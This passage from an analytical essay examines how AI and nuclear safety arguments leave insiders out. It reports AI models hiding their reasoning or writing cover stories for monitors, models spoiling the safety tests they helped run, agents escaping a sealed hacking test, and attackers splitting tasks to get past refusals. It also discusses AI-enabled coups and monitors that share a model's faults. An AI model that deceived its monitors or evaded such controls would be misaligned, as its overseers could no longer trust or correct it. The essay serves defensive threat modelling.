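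It also leaves out the staff, who would be the only people with access. Some of them may use the model without the classifiers that apply to customers, and in its 2025 security standard, Anthropic did not promise to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Suppose that each year a released model has a 6 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through outside misuse, 3 in 10,000 through its own actions and 1 in 10,000 through staff (these figures are invented). Keeping the model internal removes most of the first risk and cuts the total from about 10 in 10,000 to about 4. That is a large improvement, but 4 in 10,000 might still be too high, and a more capable model could raise it again.

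There is also less evidence about the safety of an internal model, because it lacks the kind of public use that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6 over several weeks. If only staff use a model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account or get access to test it themselves. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and no published tests support their accounts, but if they are right, close monitoring is less reassuring than it sounds.

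Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly claimed that internal use is safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company was responsible for how it used models itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation during internal development and use, and encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

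Keeping models internal probably reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders compared with releasing them. But a company would be arguing in a circle if it then claimed that internal use needs no further safeguards because only trusted staff and trained models are involved.

### Giving vetted defenders the strongest models first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offers the model for defensive use to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare.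 Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

In a May update, Anthropic said the project helped the most important defenders "gain an asymmetric advantage". The argument depends on timing. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. Attackers can't use flaws that defenders fix before then.

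After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Fixing them was slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic gave these figures for serious flaws:

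- Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 6,202.
- Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were serious.
- Anthropic had reported about 530 to the projects' maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first.
- Maintainers had fixed 75.

Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some of the fixes. But several maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In the blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, claudenews (2026) reports that the Glasswing partners had 129,000 verified findings by October, but warns that a verified flaw is not necessarily fixed. That month Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

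A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The programme, now called Daybreak, has also produced results. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI says one of its specialised models found more than 400 flaws in the core of a well-known operating system and a serious flaw, since fixed by Google, in the Chrome browser.

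### Who gets in, and what the companies check

Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most hacking work, which also hinders honest security staff. Members of the scheme face fewer blocks. The table draws on Anthropic's help page for applicants (*Cyber Verification Program*) and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

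| Level of access | Who can apply | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, and a second login step |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Evidence of past work, background checks, company-controlled devices, and up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | All the Red Team controls, a review with the US government, and up to 25 users |
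| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Proof of identity or business, and a review of the intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and a single company login |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Approval for this model and, by default, use of its API only from listed network addresses |

OpenAI requires more trust as its models improve. It reduces refusals for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol, but an organisation needs Red membership for the same treatment on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that OpenAI does not assume everyone who passes its first check is harmless.

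These checks establish who applicants are more reliably than what they will do. Anthropic reviews evidence about a Red Team applicant's work, but it asks the organisation to attest that it runs background checks. The poor vetting of Anthropic's feedback contractors shows how this can fail. A Red Team member must also confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance, which Claude can't check itself.

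### If a member is compromised

Someone who takes over a member's account gets the member's privileges, as the Binance thieves got an engineer's. Some of the controls would still limit the damage. Red Team members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, and the cap on users leaves fewer accounts to steal. The rule about network addresses should stop someone from using a GPT-6 Cyber key from an outside computer, but not from one inside the member's network.

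Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Glasswing never had the monitoring gap that affected the contractors' platforms, according to a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*. Classifiers monitored the partners but did not block them. However, Anthropic does not keep data from some organisations' internal use of the programme, which would make it harder to investigate a stolen account.

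Mythos Preview leaked on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarises a Bloomberg report that a small group on the chat service Discord had gained access to it, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. This may be the same incident as the one involving the contractors' stolen key, although the accounts differ in detail. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

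David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Every new member does add risk, but this leak came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so vetting the partners more strictly would not have prevented it. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, which is possible, but a Discord group getting access is weak evidence for it.

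Defenders could lose much of their head start if the model leaks. Suppose that software contains 1,000 serious flaws, that defenders fix 70 a month, and that attackers will have an equally good model in ten months. Without a leak, 300 flaws will remain by then. If a member of the programme leaks the model after two months, attackers can start looking when 860 remain. Without the programme, they would have started eight months later, with all 1,000 flaws unfixed. Whether the programme was worthwhile depends on the chance of a leak, the speed of repairs and how much harm attackers could do in those eight months.

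The claim that vetted access favours defence is therefore a comparison that could turn out to be false. OpenAI treats it as one, saying in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards. The definition of "defender" could still be circular if a company counted everything its approved members did as defence.

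### Letting responsible developers get there first

When it announced Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The company makes a similar argument about itself in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers in the lead than leave that position to others.

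The best defence of this view is also a comparison. A developer six months ahead can spend several of those months on safety and still be first, but one level with a careless rival can't slow down without falling behind. A government might likewise want a democracy, rather than a hostile dictatorship, to be the first to have AI that can break into most computer systems.

What this view can leave out is an attack by the leaders themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have normally needed soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. If AI systems can do their work, that check disappears. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

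- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems with a hidden loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials are the only people with AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and they use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

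A well-aligned model does not remove this danger if "aligned" means that it does what its developer wants, because the leader of a coup needs obedience. A leader's good record is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because the leader built it while other people could still refuse to help.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, test their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

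One reply is that leaders would not gain such an advantage quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy because people and institutions change slowly. If they are right, courts, legislatures and rivals will have time to respond. That is more reassuring about replacing an army than about exclusive access, since a small group could use a model for hacking or planning without waiting for others to adopt it.

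Another objection is that sharing powerful systems makes theft and misuse more likely. This is true even of the limited sharing that Davidson and his colleagues propose. Sharing with a limited number of groups is much safer than a public release, but each group adds people who could leak or misuse the model. Keeping the strongest models internal reduces misuse by outsiders but gives a company's leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

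A defender of the race could also answer that somebody has to be first, and that a coup in a democracy is less likely than abuse by a dictatorship with few checks on its power. That may well be true, but only because democracies have those checks, so it is a reason to adopt the remedies as well as to want democracies ahead. The argument becomes circular if the leading company or government says it needs no checks because it is the responsible one.

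### Claude's instruction to refuse Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to put one of these checks into the model. Its constitution tells Claude not to help anyone seize or concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and his colleagues. People who grab power have needed many others to cooperate, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, as a soldier or official might. Claude should consider whether those seeking power are using a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme attempts to take illegitimate control, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement.

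This safeguard is unusual because it names the company that wrote it as a possible attacker. If training makes Claude follow the rule reliably, an executive who wanted its help with a coup would have to deceive it, retrain it or use another model. Retraining would normally involve other staff, who might object.

The rule is less useful against someone who controls Claude's training. Anthropic's leaders can rewrite the constitution. The version published in January 2026 covered the company's main, generally available models but not all of its specialised ones, and a group planning a coup would presumably prefer a specialised model that nobody outside the company had seen. Claude could also fail to recognise its part in a plan if someone divided the work into harmless-looking tasks, as the hackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

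Citing the constitution as proof that Anthropic's leaders could not misuse Claude would be circular, since the safeguard lasts only as long as they choose to keep it. Better evidence would come from outside testers who posed as senior executives and asked the company's strongest internal models to help with such misuse, and who could also check whether anyone had trained a version without the safeguard.

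### The Center for AI Safety's challenge to Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics attacked its claim to be a responsible leader. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call the company's conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents this as a gap between Anthropic's public image and its actions.

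More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center's own newsletter. They included Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. Some signatories run other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but that doesn't affect whether the criticism is correct.

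The signatories say that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It has weakened some, including those on insiders and on pausing development. The word "quietly" is less fair because the company published both changes, though Greenblatt made the same complaint about the change on insiders.

Anthropic says it can take part in the race and still hold back. Its spokesperson told Mills, "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and noted the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In September its head of alignment had quoted an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

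A company can consistently warn about a technology while building it if others would build it anyway, less carefully. But every leading developer can say this about its rivals, and each company's progress puts pressure on the others to keep going. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that its rivals would continue at much the same speed if it slowed down. That is harder to assume because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. If both companies would accept joint limits, neither can justify racing by pointing to the other, although they might still point to Google or to developers in China.

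## What the cases share and when leaving insiders out is justified

In all eight cases, people relied on a group whose members could have caused harm, often with little evidence about how likely they were to do so.

| Case | Protected group | Safeguard | What people took for granted | Argued, defined or unsaid | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI's search for a spy | FBI staff | Vetting at hiring, and trust | The spy worked somewhere else | Argued from partial evidence, then built into the rule for opening inquiries | The FBI bought a KGB file with a recording of the spy |
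| Germanwings | Airline pilots | Medical checks | Whoever locked the cockpit door wanted to land safely | Unsaid | A co-pilot crashed a plane |
| Anthropic's 2025 security standard | Staff with access to systems that process model weights | Vetting and two-party control | Too few of them could steal the weights to affect the risk much | Argued, and written into a definition | Anthropic published the change, and critics objected |
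| Contractors without filters | About 50,000 contractors | Vendors' screening | "Internal" traffic needed no filter | Unsaid, but built into software | Anthropic found the setting |
| Models that check their own safety | Claude models | Safety training | The model had not spoiled the tests it helped to run | Argued, mostly openly | Anthropic gave a warning, and METR asked questions |
| Agents in hacking tests | Models under test | A sealed test environment | The seal held | Stated as fact, but not checked | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
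| Attacks using safeguarded models | Models trained to refuse | Refusal training and classifiers | A model can recognise every harmful request | Unsaid premise of a broader claim | Anthropic caught attackers using Claude |
| Trusted developers and users | AI companies, their staff and vetted customers | Vetting and reputation | Members would do less harm than whoever else might have the model | Argued, as a comparison | A restricted model leaked, and employees talked to Axios |

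Anthropic found the contractors' missing filters and the misuse of Claude, and was the first to warn about models repairing their own tests. In the other five cases, the gap came to light through a purchased file, a crash, outside critics, a break-in or a leak. We would expect this of organisations that weren't looking for attackers within the group. It also means there are probably similar gaps nobody has found.

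### Four ways to leave a group out

**Exclusion by definition** removes the group through the choice of words. Anthropic did this openly in its footnote on "sophisticated insiders", and the software setting that treated contractors' traffic as "internal" did it by accident. Bunn and Sagan point out a similar problem in the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on insider threats, which defines an insider as an "adversary" with authorised access, and an adversary as someone who performs or attempts a malicious act. That could leave out Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its poor security. It would also leave out an AI model that attacks a real company because it thinks it is in an exercise.

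**Exclusion by vetting** means treating a past check as proof of future conduct. Airlines did this with pilots' medical certificates. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan called a background check a "snapshot". Such a check can't show what a person will believe, owe or fear five years later.

In **exclusion by self-checking**, the evidence about a group comes from the group itself. The FBI investigated its own staff, pilots reported their own illnesses, and Claude models graded other Claude models. Bunn and Sagan describe a blatant example at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Wackenhut, the company that guarded the plant, told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded when they were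 "shot". The guards scored "outstanding", and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses.

**Defences aimed only at outsiders** may not involve any claim about the insiders. The cockpit door that kept hijackers out also kept out the captain. Keeping a dangerous AI model inside the company that built it has the same weakness, because it doesn't protect against people in the company.

One organisation can do several of these at once. The FBI relied on vetting, investigated itself and searched outside its own ranks.

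### Which cases are circular

The FBI's rule for opening inquiries was the only strictly circular case, because it required a suspect before anyone had looked for one. Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6 was circular in one part and supported by other evidence in the rest. In the circular part, the evidence that the model could not hide bad aims depended partly on the claim that it probably had none.

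The cockpit door and the contractors' platforms were cases of omission. The hacking tests relied on a false premise that someone could have checked. Anthropic's 2025 security standard openly limited its scope but did not make clear how large the excluded group was. The claim that refusal training stops attackers goes further than the evidence. The arguments for trusted developers are comparisons, and they become circular only if someone treats membership as proof of good conduct.

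Circular reasoning therefore seems to be rare, as it was among the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in real safety cases. But an omission can leave an organisation just as exposed as a circular argument. The distinction still matters because each problem has a different remedy. An omission needs an addition to the threat model, a doubtful premise needs a test, an exclusion needs a justification, and a circular argument needs evidence that does not assume its conclusion.

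### Every threat model leaves something out

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that organisations will never have enough money to prevent every incident, so they have to decide which losses they could accept.

The nuclear industry makes this choice explicit. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains that regulators set a "design basis threat", which specifies how many attackers a site must be able to defeat and what those attackers can do. US weapons facilities have to meet a higher standard than power plants, and some lower-risk sites have none. Society accepts the remaining risk of a larger attack. Bunn calls setting the limit "inevitably a political process". The US regulator raised the limit for power plants in 2003, but it reportedly still covered far fewer attackers than the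 four teams of four or five men who carried out the attacks of 11 September.

This is a good defence of leaving some insiders out, but it doesn't support the claim that they are harmless. Similarly, showing that a power plant can defeat five attackers doesn't show that a group of six will never come.

### Everyone has to trust something

Adding guards to watch other guards has no obvious end, because a second guard who watches the first may also need watching.

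Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how serious this problem is for software. Ken Thompson, a programmer known for his work on the Unix operating system, gave the lecture when he received the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. His example was a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. The attack has three steps:

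1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it puts both changes into the new version.
3. The attacker installs this compiler and deletes both changes from the source code.

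From then on, the source code of both programs looks clean, but every new compiler contains the flaw and passes it on. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He could have used other tools for the attack, even the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find. He suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, but that helps little if they are the suspects.

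Thompson was right that checking has to stop somewhere, but some stopping places are better than others. An annotated copy of his lecture mentions a countermeasure called "diverse double-compiling", from David A. Wheeler's later PhD dissertation. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one. If they match, either the suspect compiler matches its source or the unrelated one contains the same backdoor. The reviewer still has to trust something, but to avoid detection an attacker would have needed to corrupt both compilers in the same way.

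A safety case can rest on an assumption that nobody has checked, as long as that assumption isn't the claim the case is meant to prove. When people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude models had graded, Anthropic still had to trust those readers, but it no longer had to trust Claude's reports about Claude.

### Suspicion has costs, and extra guards can add risk

*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a report by the research organisation RAND, warns that checks on staff can become burdensome enough to obstruct the work they are meant to protect. It adds that no organisation can operate without some trust in people at every level.

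Harsh treatment may even create attackers. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of sabotage against computer systems in which 92 per cent of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. The study covered only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many unhappy employees turn to sabotage, but it is a reason not to treat everyone as a suspect.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) adds that more security staff can mean less security. He was responding to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 2001. His argument has three parts:

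- Each new guard might be an attacker. Sagan compares this to adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that all of them will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane.
- Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to deal with any problem.
- People who feel safer may take more risks.

Bunn agreed that these effects were possible and added others. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that, at some US nuclear plants after 2001, longer hours had tired the existing guards, while pressure to hire quickly had led to weaker background checks and shorter training. But he pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong the effects were, and that whether adding guards helps depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers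 everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, the force quickly becomes almost 100 per cent effective and stays that way well beyond 15 guards.

Bunn also argued that more guards can reduce the danger from insiders. A site needs enough staff before it can require two people to be present for every critical task. One traitor among five guards fighting three attackers could decide the outcome, but one among 20 probably could not.

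Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported the first two parts of Sagan's argument but not the third. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan explains that the model keeps the organisation's capacity to supervise guards fixed while the number of guards grows. The simulation is therefore better evidence about hiring guards without hiring supervisors than about hiring guards in general.

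Sagan's first point counts against leaving insiders out. Extra guards are a danger only if guards can be attackers, so someone who assumes that vetted guards are loyal can't use this argument. The harms of suspicion are a reason to choose controls carefully, which an organisation can do only after considering what its insiders could do.

### Are insider attacks too rare to matter?

Most staff never attack their employer, so an organisation might reasonably spend its money on defending against other attacks. Whether that is justified depends partly on how common those other attacks are. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Such thefts are rare, but a defence aimed only at outsiders would not have covered the insiders involved.

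Bunn and Sagan also cite two figures from Hoffman and colleagues' study of 62 insider crimes at non-nuclear sites, including bank robberies, embezzlement and the theft of aircraft parts. Guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites, and conspiracies between insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes.

The sample has serious limits. Hoffman and colleagues started with 97 incidents. They dropped 22, mainly because too little public information was available or the crime was unsolved, and another 13 because the organisations wouldn't cooperate. The sample therefore excludes insiders who were never caught. None of the organisations had security comparable to that of a nuclear site. Hoffman and colleagues chose crimes that resembled possible nuclear ones, and they call their results "descriptive".

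The 41 per cent is a share of crimes already known to involve an insider, not of all guards or all thefts. To find out whether guards are more dangerous than other employees, we would also need to know how many of each worked at these sites. But the figure is enough to refute a claim that guards are never the thieves.

The 10 per cent figure for conspiracies looks too low even for this sample. Insiders worked with outsiders in 32 of the 62 crimes, and eight of those 32 involved more than one insider. Those eight alone make up 13 per cent of the total, without counting the crimes that insiders planned entirely among themselves.

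Nuclear security experts nevertheless tend to dismiss conspiracies. Bunn and Harrell surveyed experts from 18 countries in 2012 for *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (2014). Experts from 11 countries thought a single insider was a somewhat or highly credible threat, but only four said the same of a small group of insiders. Eight called such a group modestly credible and six called it not credible. (Bunn and Sagan write that nobody rated it highly credible, but the survey's chart shows that one country did.) Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

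Some experts may have been reasoning in a circle. The survey also asked about a lone outsider, and experts from four countries said that threat was not credible. From conversations with the experts, Bunn and Harrell concluded that many of them meant their sites were secure enough to stop one person. That is a reasonable judgement about a site's existing defences, but if a regulator used it to decide whether the site needed those defences, the regulator would be citing the defences as proof that they were unnecessary. Bunn and Harrell think different ideas of "credible" may also explain other disagreements in the survey, possibly including the ratings for insiders.

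### The Northern Bank robbery

The experts may also have assumed that a conspiracy requires two disloyal people to find each other. The thieves who robbed the Northern Bank in 2004, allegedly linked to the Provisional Irish Republican Army, didn't need disloyal managers to get past the bank's two-manager rule. They went to both managers' homes dressed as policemen and took their families hostage. At the Stanford panel, Sagan described the staff as loyal to the bank but also to their families.

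A rule that requires two people works best if whatever compromises one is unlikely to compromise the other. Suppose one manager in 1,000 is willing to rob the bank. If two managers' intentions are independent, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. But a gang that can kidnap one family can probably kidnap two, so the chance that both managers will open the vault is close to the chance that such a gang targets the bank. Vetting can't do much about this, because honest managers also care about their families.

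Two copies of an AI model are even less independent than two managers. They have had the same training, so an attacker who can trick one can probably trick the other. They can also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, without the risks a human conspirator takes in approaching a colleague. The 10 per cent figure for human conspiracies is therefore a poor guide to AI systems.

### What newer figures add

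More recent research covers many more cases but measures different things. Gardner and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, draw on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted an insider or held one liable. Like the RAND sample, this leaves out people who were never caught. They also cite a 2017 US survey in which organisations attributed 20 per cent of electronic crimes to known or suspected insiders. That suggests insiders are a non-negligible minority of attackers, although the survey depends on organisations correctly identifying who attacked them.

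*Strengthen Security Culture & Mitigate Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, measures precautions rather than attacks. It found that the typical country with weapons-usable nuclear material scored low on preventing insider threats and had not improved since the previous edition of NTI's index.

A lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if the means of detecting them are poor. Bunn and Sagan report that some stolen nuclear material disappeared without anyone noticing. They also cite a study of 120 types of seal meant to reveal tampering. The researchers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that an ordinary inspection would find, so a manager who finds every seal intact has learned little about whether anyone has opened the containers.

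Even a rare attack may be worth planning for. If a site has a 1 per cent chance of a serious insider attack each year, it has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years. That risk might be tolerable for a shop, but it probably isn't for a site that stores bomb material or a model that could help make a biological weapon.

### Conditions for leaving insiders out

An exclusion is justified if its author states it, estimates its size, supports it with independent evidence and carries it into the final risk estimate.

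A safety argument should state which insiders it leaves out and why. Anthropic did this in its 2025 security standard, but not for the contractors in its February 2026 risk report.

Organisations also have to keep repeating that they have excluded an event, or people may start to believe it can't happen. Bunn and Sagan give an example from Japan, where nuclear companies and officials had long told the public that their plants were absolutely safe. In 2010 a prefecture planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national safety agency advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The following year an earthquake and tsunami caused the disaster at Fukushima, where the plant's accident plan had called a severe accident "practically unthinkable".

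An author who leaves insiders out of a safety argument should say how many people or systems are excluded, what access they have and how much damage one of them could do. "A relatively small number" is too vague, as the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners showed. A small group can also be more dangerous than a large one if its members have more access.

**Independent evidence should support the exclusion.** The evidence should come from outside the excluded group, and it should be evidence that could have shown the exclusion to be a mistake. The CIA manager whom investigators suspected during the hunt for Hanssen passed such a test, because operations he could have betrayed had survived. Passing a background check is not enough unless someone has measured how often people who pass later do harm.

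**The final estimate should account for the insiders left out.** In an invented example, an AI company puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 4 in 10,000, leaving out 80 engineers it considers trustworthy. If each engineer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one that year, together they add about 8 in 10,000, which brings the total to about 12 in 10,000. That is three times the company's figure, even though each engineer is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the company can't estimate the engineers' share, it can still publish the 4 in 10,000, provided it says in the same sentence that the figure assumes none of them will attack.

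## How to write a threat model that includes the protected group

To include the protected group in a threat model, the author works out what each member could do and accepts that one of them might attack. This does not accuse anyone in the group. The procedure is the same for guards, engineers, AI models and the auditors who check on them.

### Six steps

1. List every person and AI system with access to what needs protecting, including overseers such as guards, auditors, monitors and the administrators who keep the logs. Start from records of who and what actually connects, because a list written from memory can miss a group as large as Anthropic's 50,000 contractors.
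2. Write each of them in as a possible attacker and describe how it could happen. A person might be disloyal, coerced or deceived. An AI model might be misaligned, or someone might deceive it or take over the account that gives it instructions.
3. Go through the safety case and note whose good conduct each claim relies on.
4. Delete these assumptions of loyalty one agent at a time and see which claims survive. If a single cause could compromise several agents, such as copies of one model, delete the assumptions about all of them together.
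5. For each claim that fails, look for evidence that the agent concerned could not have produced, altered or selected.
6. State the risk that remains, with the insiders' share included in the total.

Suppose an AI company uses one of its models to write code and another to monitor the first. The table applies steps 3 to 5 to four claims from the company's hypothetical safety case.

| Claim | Whose good conduct it relies on | What might have happened instead | Evidence from elsewhere |
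|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has copied the model weights | The administrators who keep the access logs | An administrator copied them and deleted the entry | Traffic records that a separate team keeps and the administrators cannot edit |
| The coding model has not tampered with its tests | The coding model and the engineers who approve its changes | The model weakened a test and a tired engineer approved it | Results from a copy of the tests that the model has never been able to change |
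| The monitor would catch a hostile coding model | The monitor | The monitor ignores some kinds of attack | Attempts by people to get harmful actions past it |
| An outside evaluator found no serious problem | The evaluator and the staff who chose what to show it | Staff held back the worst records | A random sample that the evaluator draws from all the records |

Some claims will have no independent evidence to support them. The company can then restrict the agent's access, add a control that works even if the agent is hostile, or keep the claim as an explicit assumption. Independent evidence can fail too. The team that keeps the traffic records might help an administrator steal the weights, but the theft would then require people in two teams to cooperate.

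A claim that loses its support in step 4 may still be true. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests also suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

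### A thousand people with access

Suppose 1,000 people have access to a company's model weights. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting to steal them, and half of all attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.5)^1000 ≈ 4.9 per cent

If outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in the same year, the chance of a theft by anyone is

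1 − (1 − 0.049) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 5.8 per cent

A safety case that considers only outsiders would put the total risk at 1 per cent, about a sixth of the real figure. It would also lead the company to spend its money badly. Halving the risk from outsiders would lower the total only to about 5.4 per cent. Requiring a second person's approval would lower it to about 1.5 per cent, if that cut the insiders' success rate from 50 to 5 per cent.

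The 1 in 10,000 figure is disputable, because no real company knows how often its staff would attempt theft. But in this example, insiders are as dangerous as outsiders even if only 1 in 50,000 attempts theft each year. To justify leaving insiders out, the company would have to show that the rate is well below that, and its own record is too short to do so. Ten years without an attempt would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000, assuming the company would have noticed every attempt.

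### A monitor that shares the model's fault

In the second example, a coding model has a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned, and if it is, it will attempt serious harm. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of such attempts leaves a risk of

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent

But a monitor from the same company may share the coding model's fault, and might then miss 90 per cent of its attempts:

0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8 per cent

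The monitor then removes only a tenth of the risk. A developer usually doesn't know which situation it is in. If there is a one in five chance that the monitor shares the fault, the risk is about 0.5 per cent, and more than two thirds of that comes from this possibility.

Adding an unrelated monitor would help a great deal, even if it were worse than the first, whereas adding another copy of the first would hardly help. If the unrelated monitor missed 30 per cent of attempts, independently of the first, the two together would miss less than 0.2 per cent.

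The developer also has to find out how much the monitor misses without relying on the monitor itself, for example by having skilled people attack it. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes two such exercises from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered previously unreported weaknesses. People may still not think of the attacks a model would choose, so a monitor that survives such an exercise could miss them.

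### How nuclear regulators and computer security treat insiders

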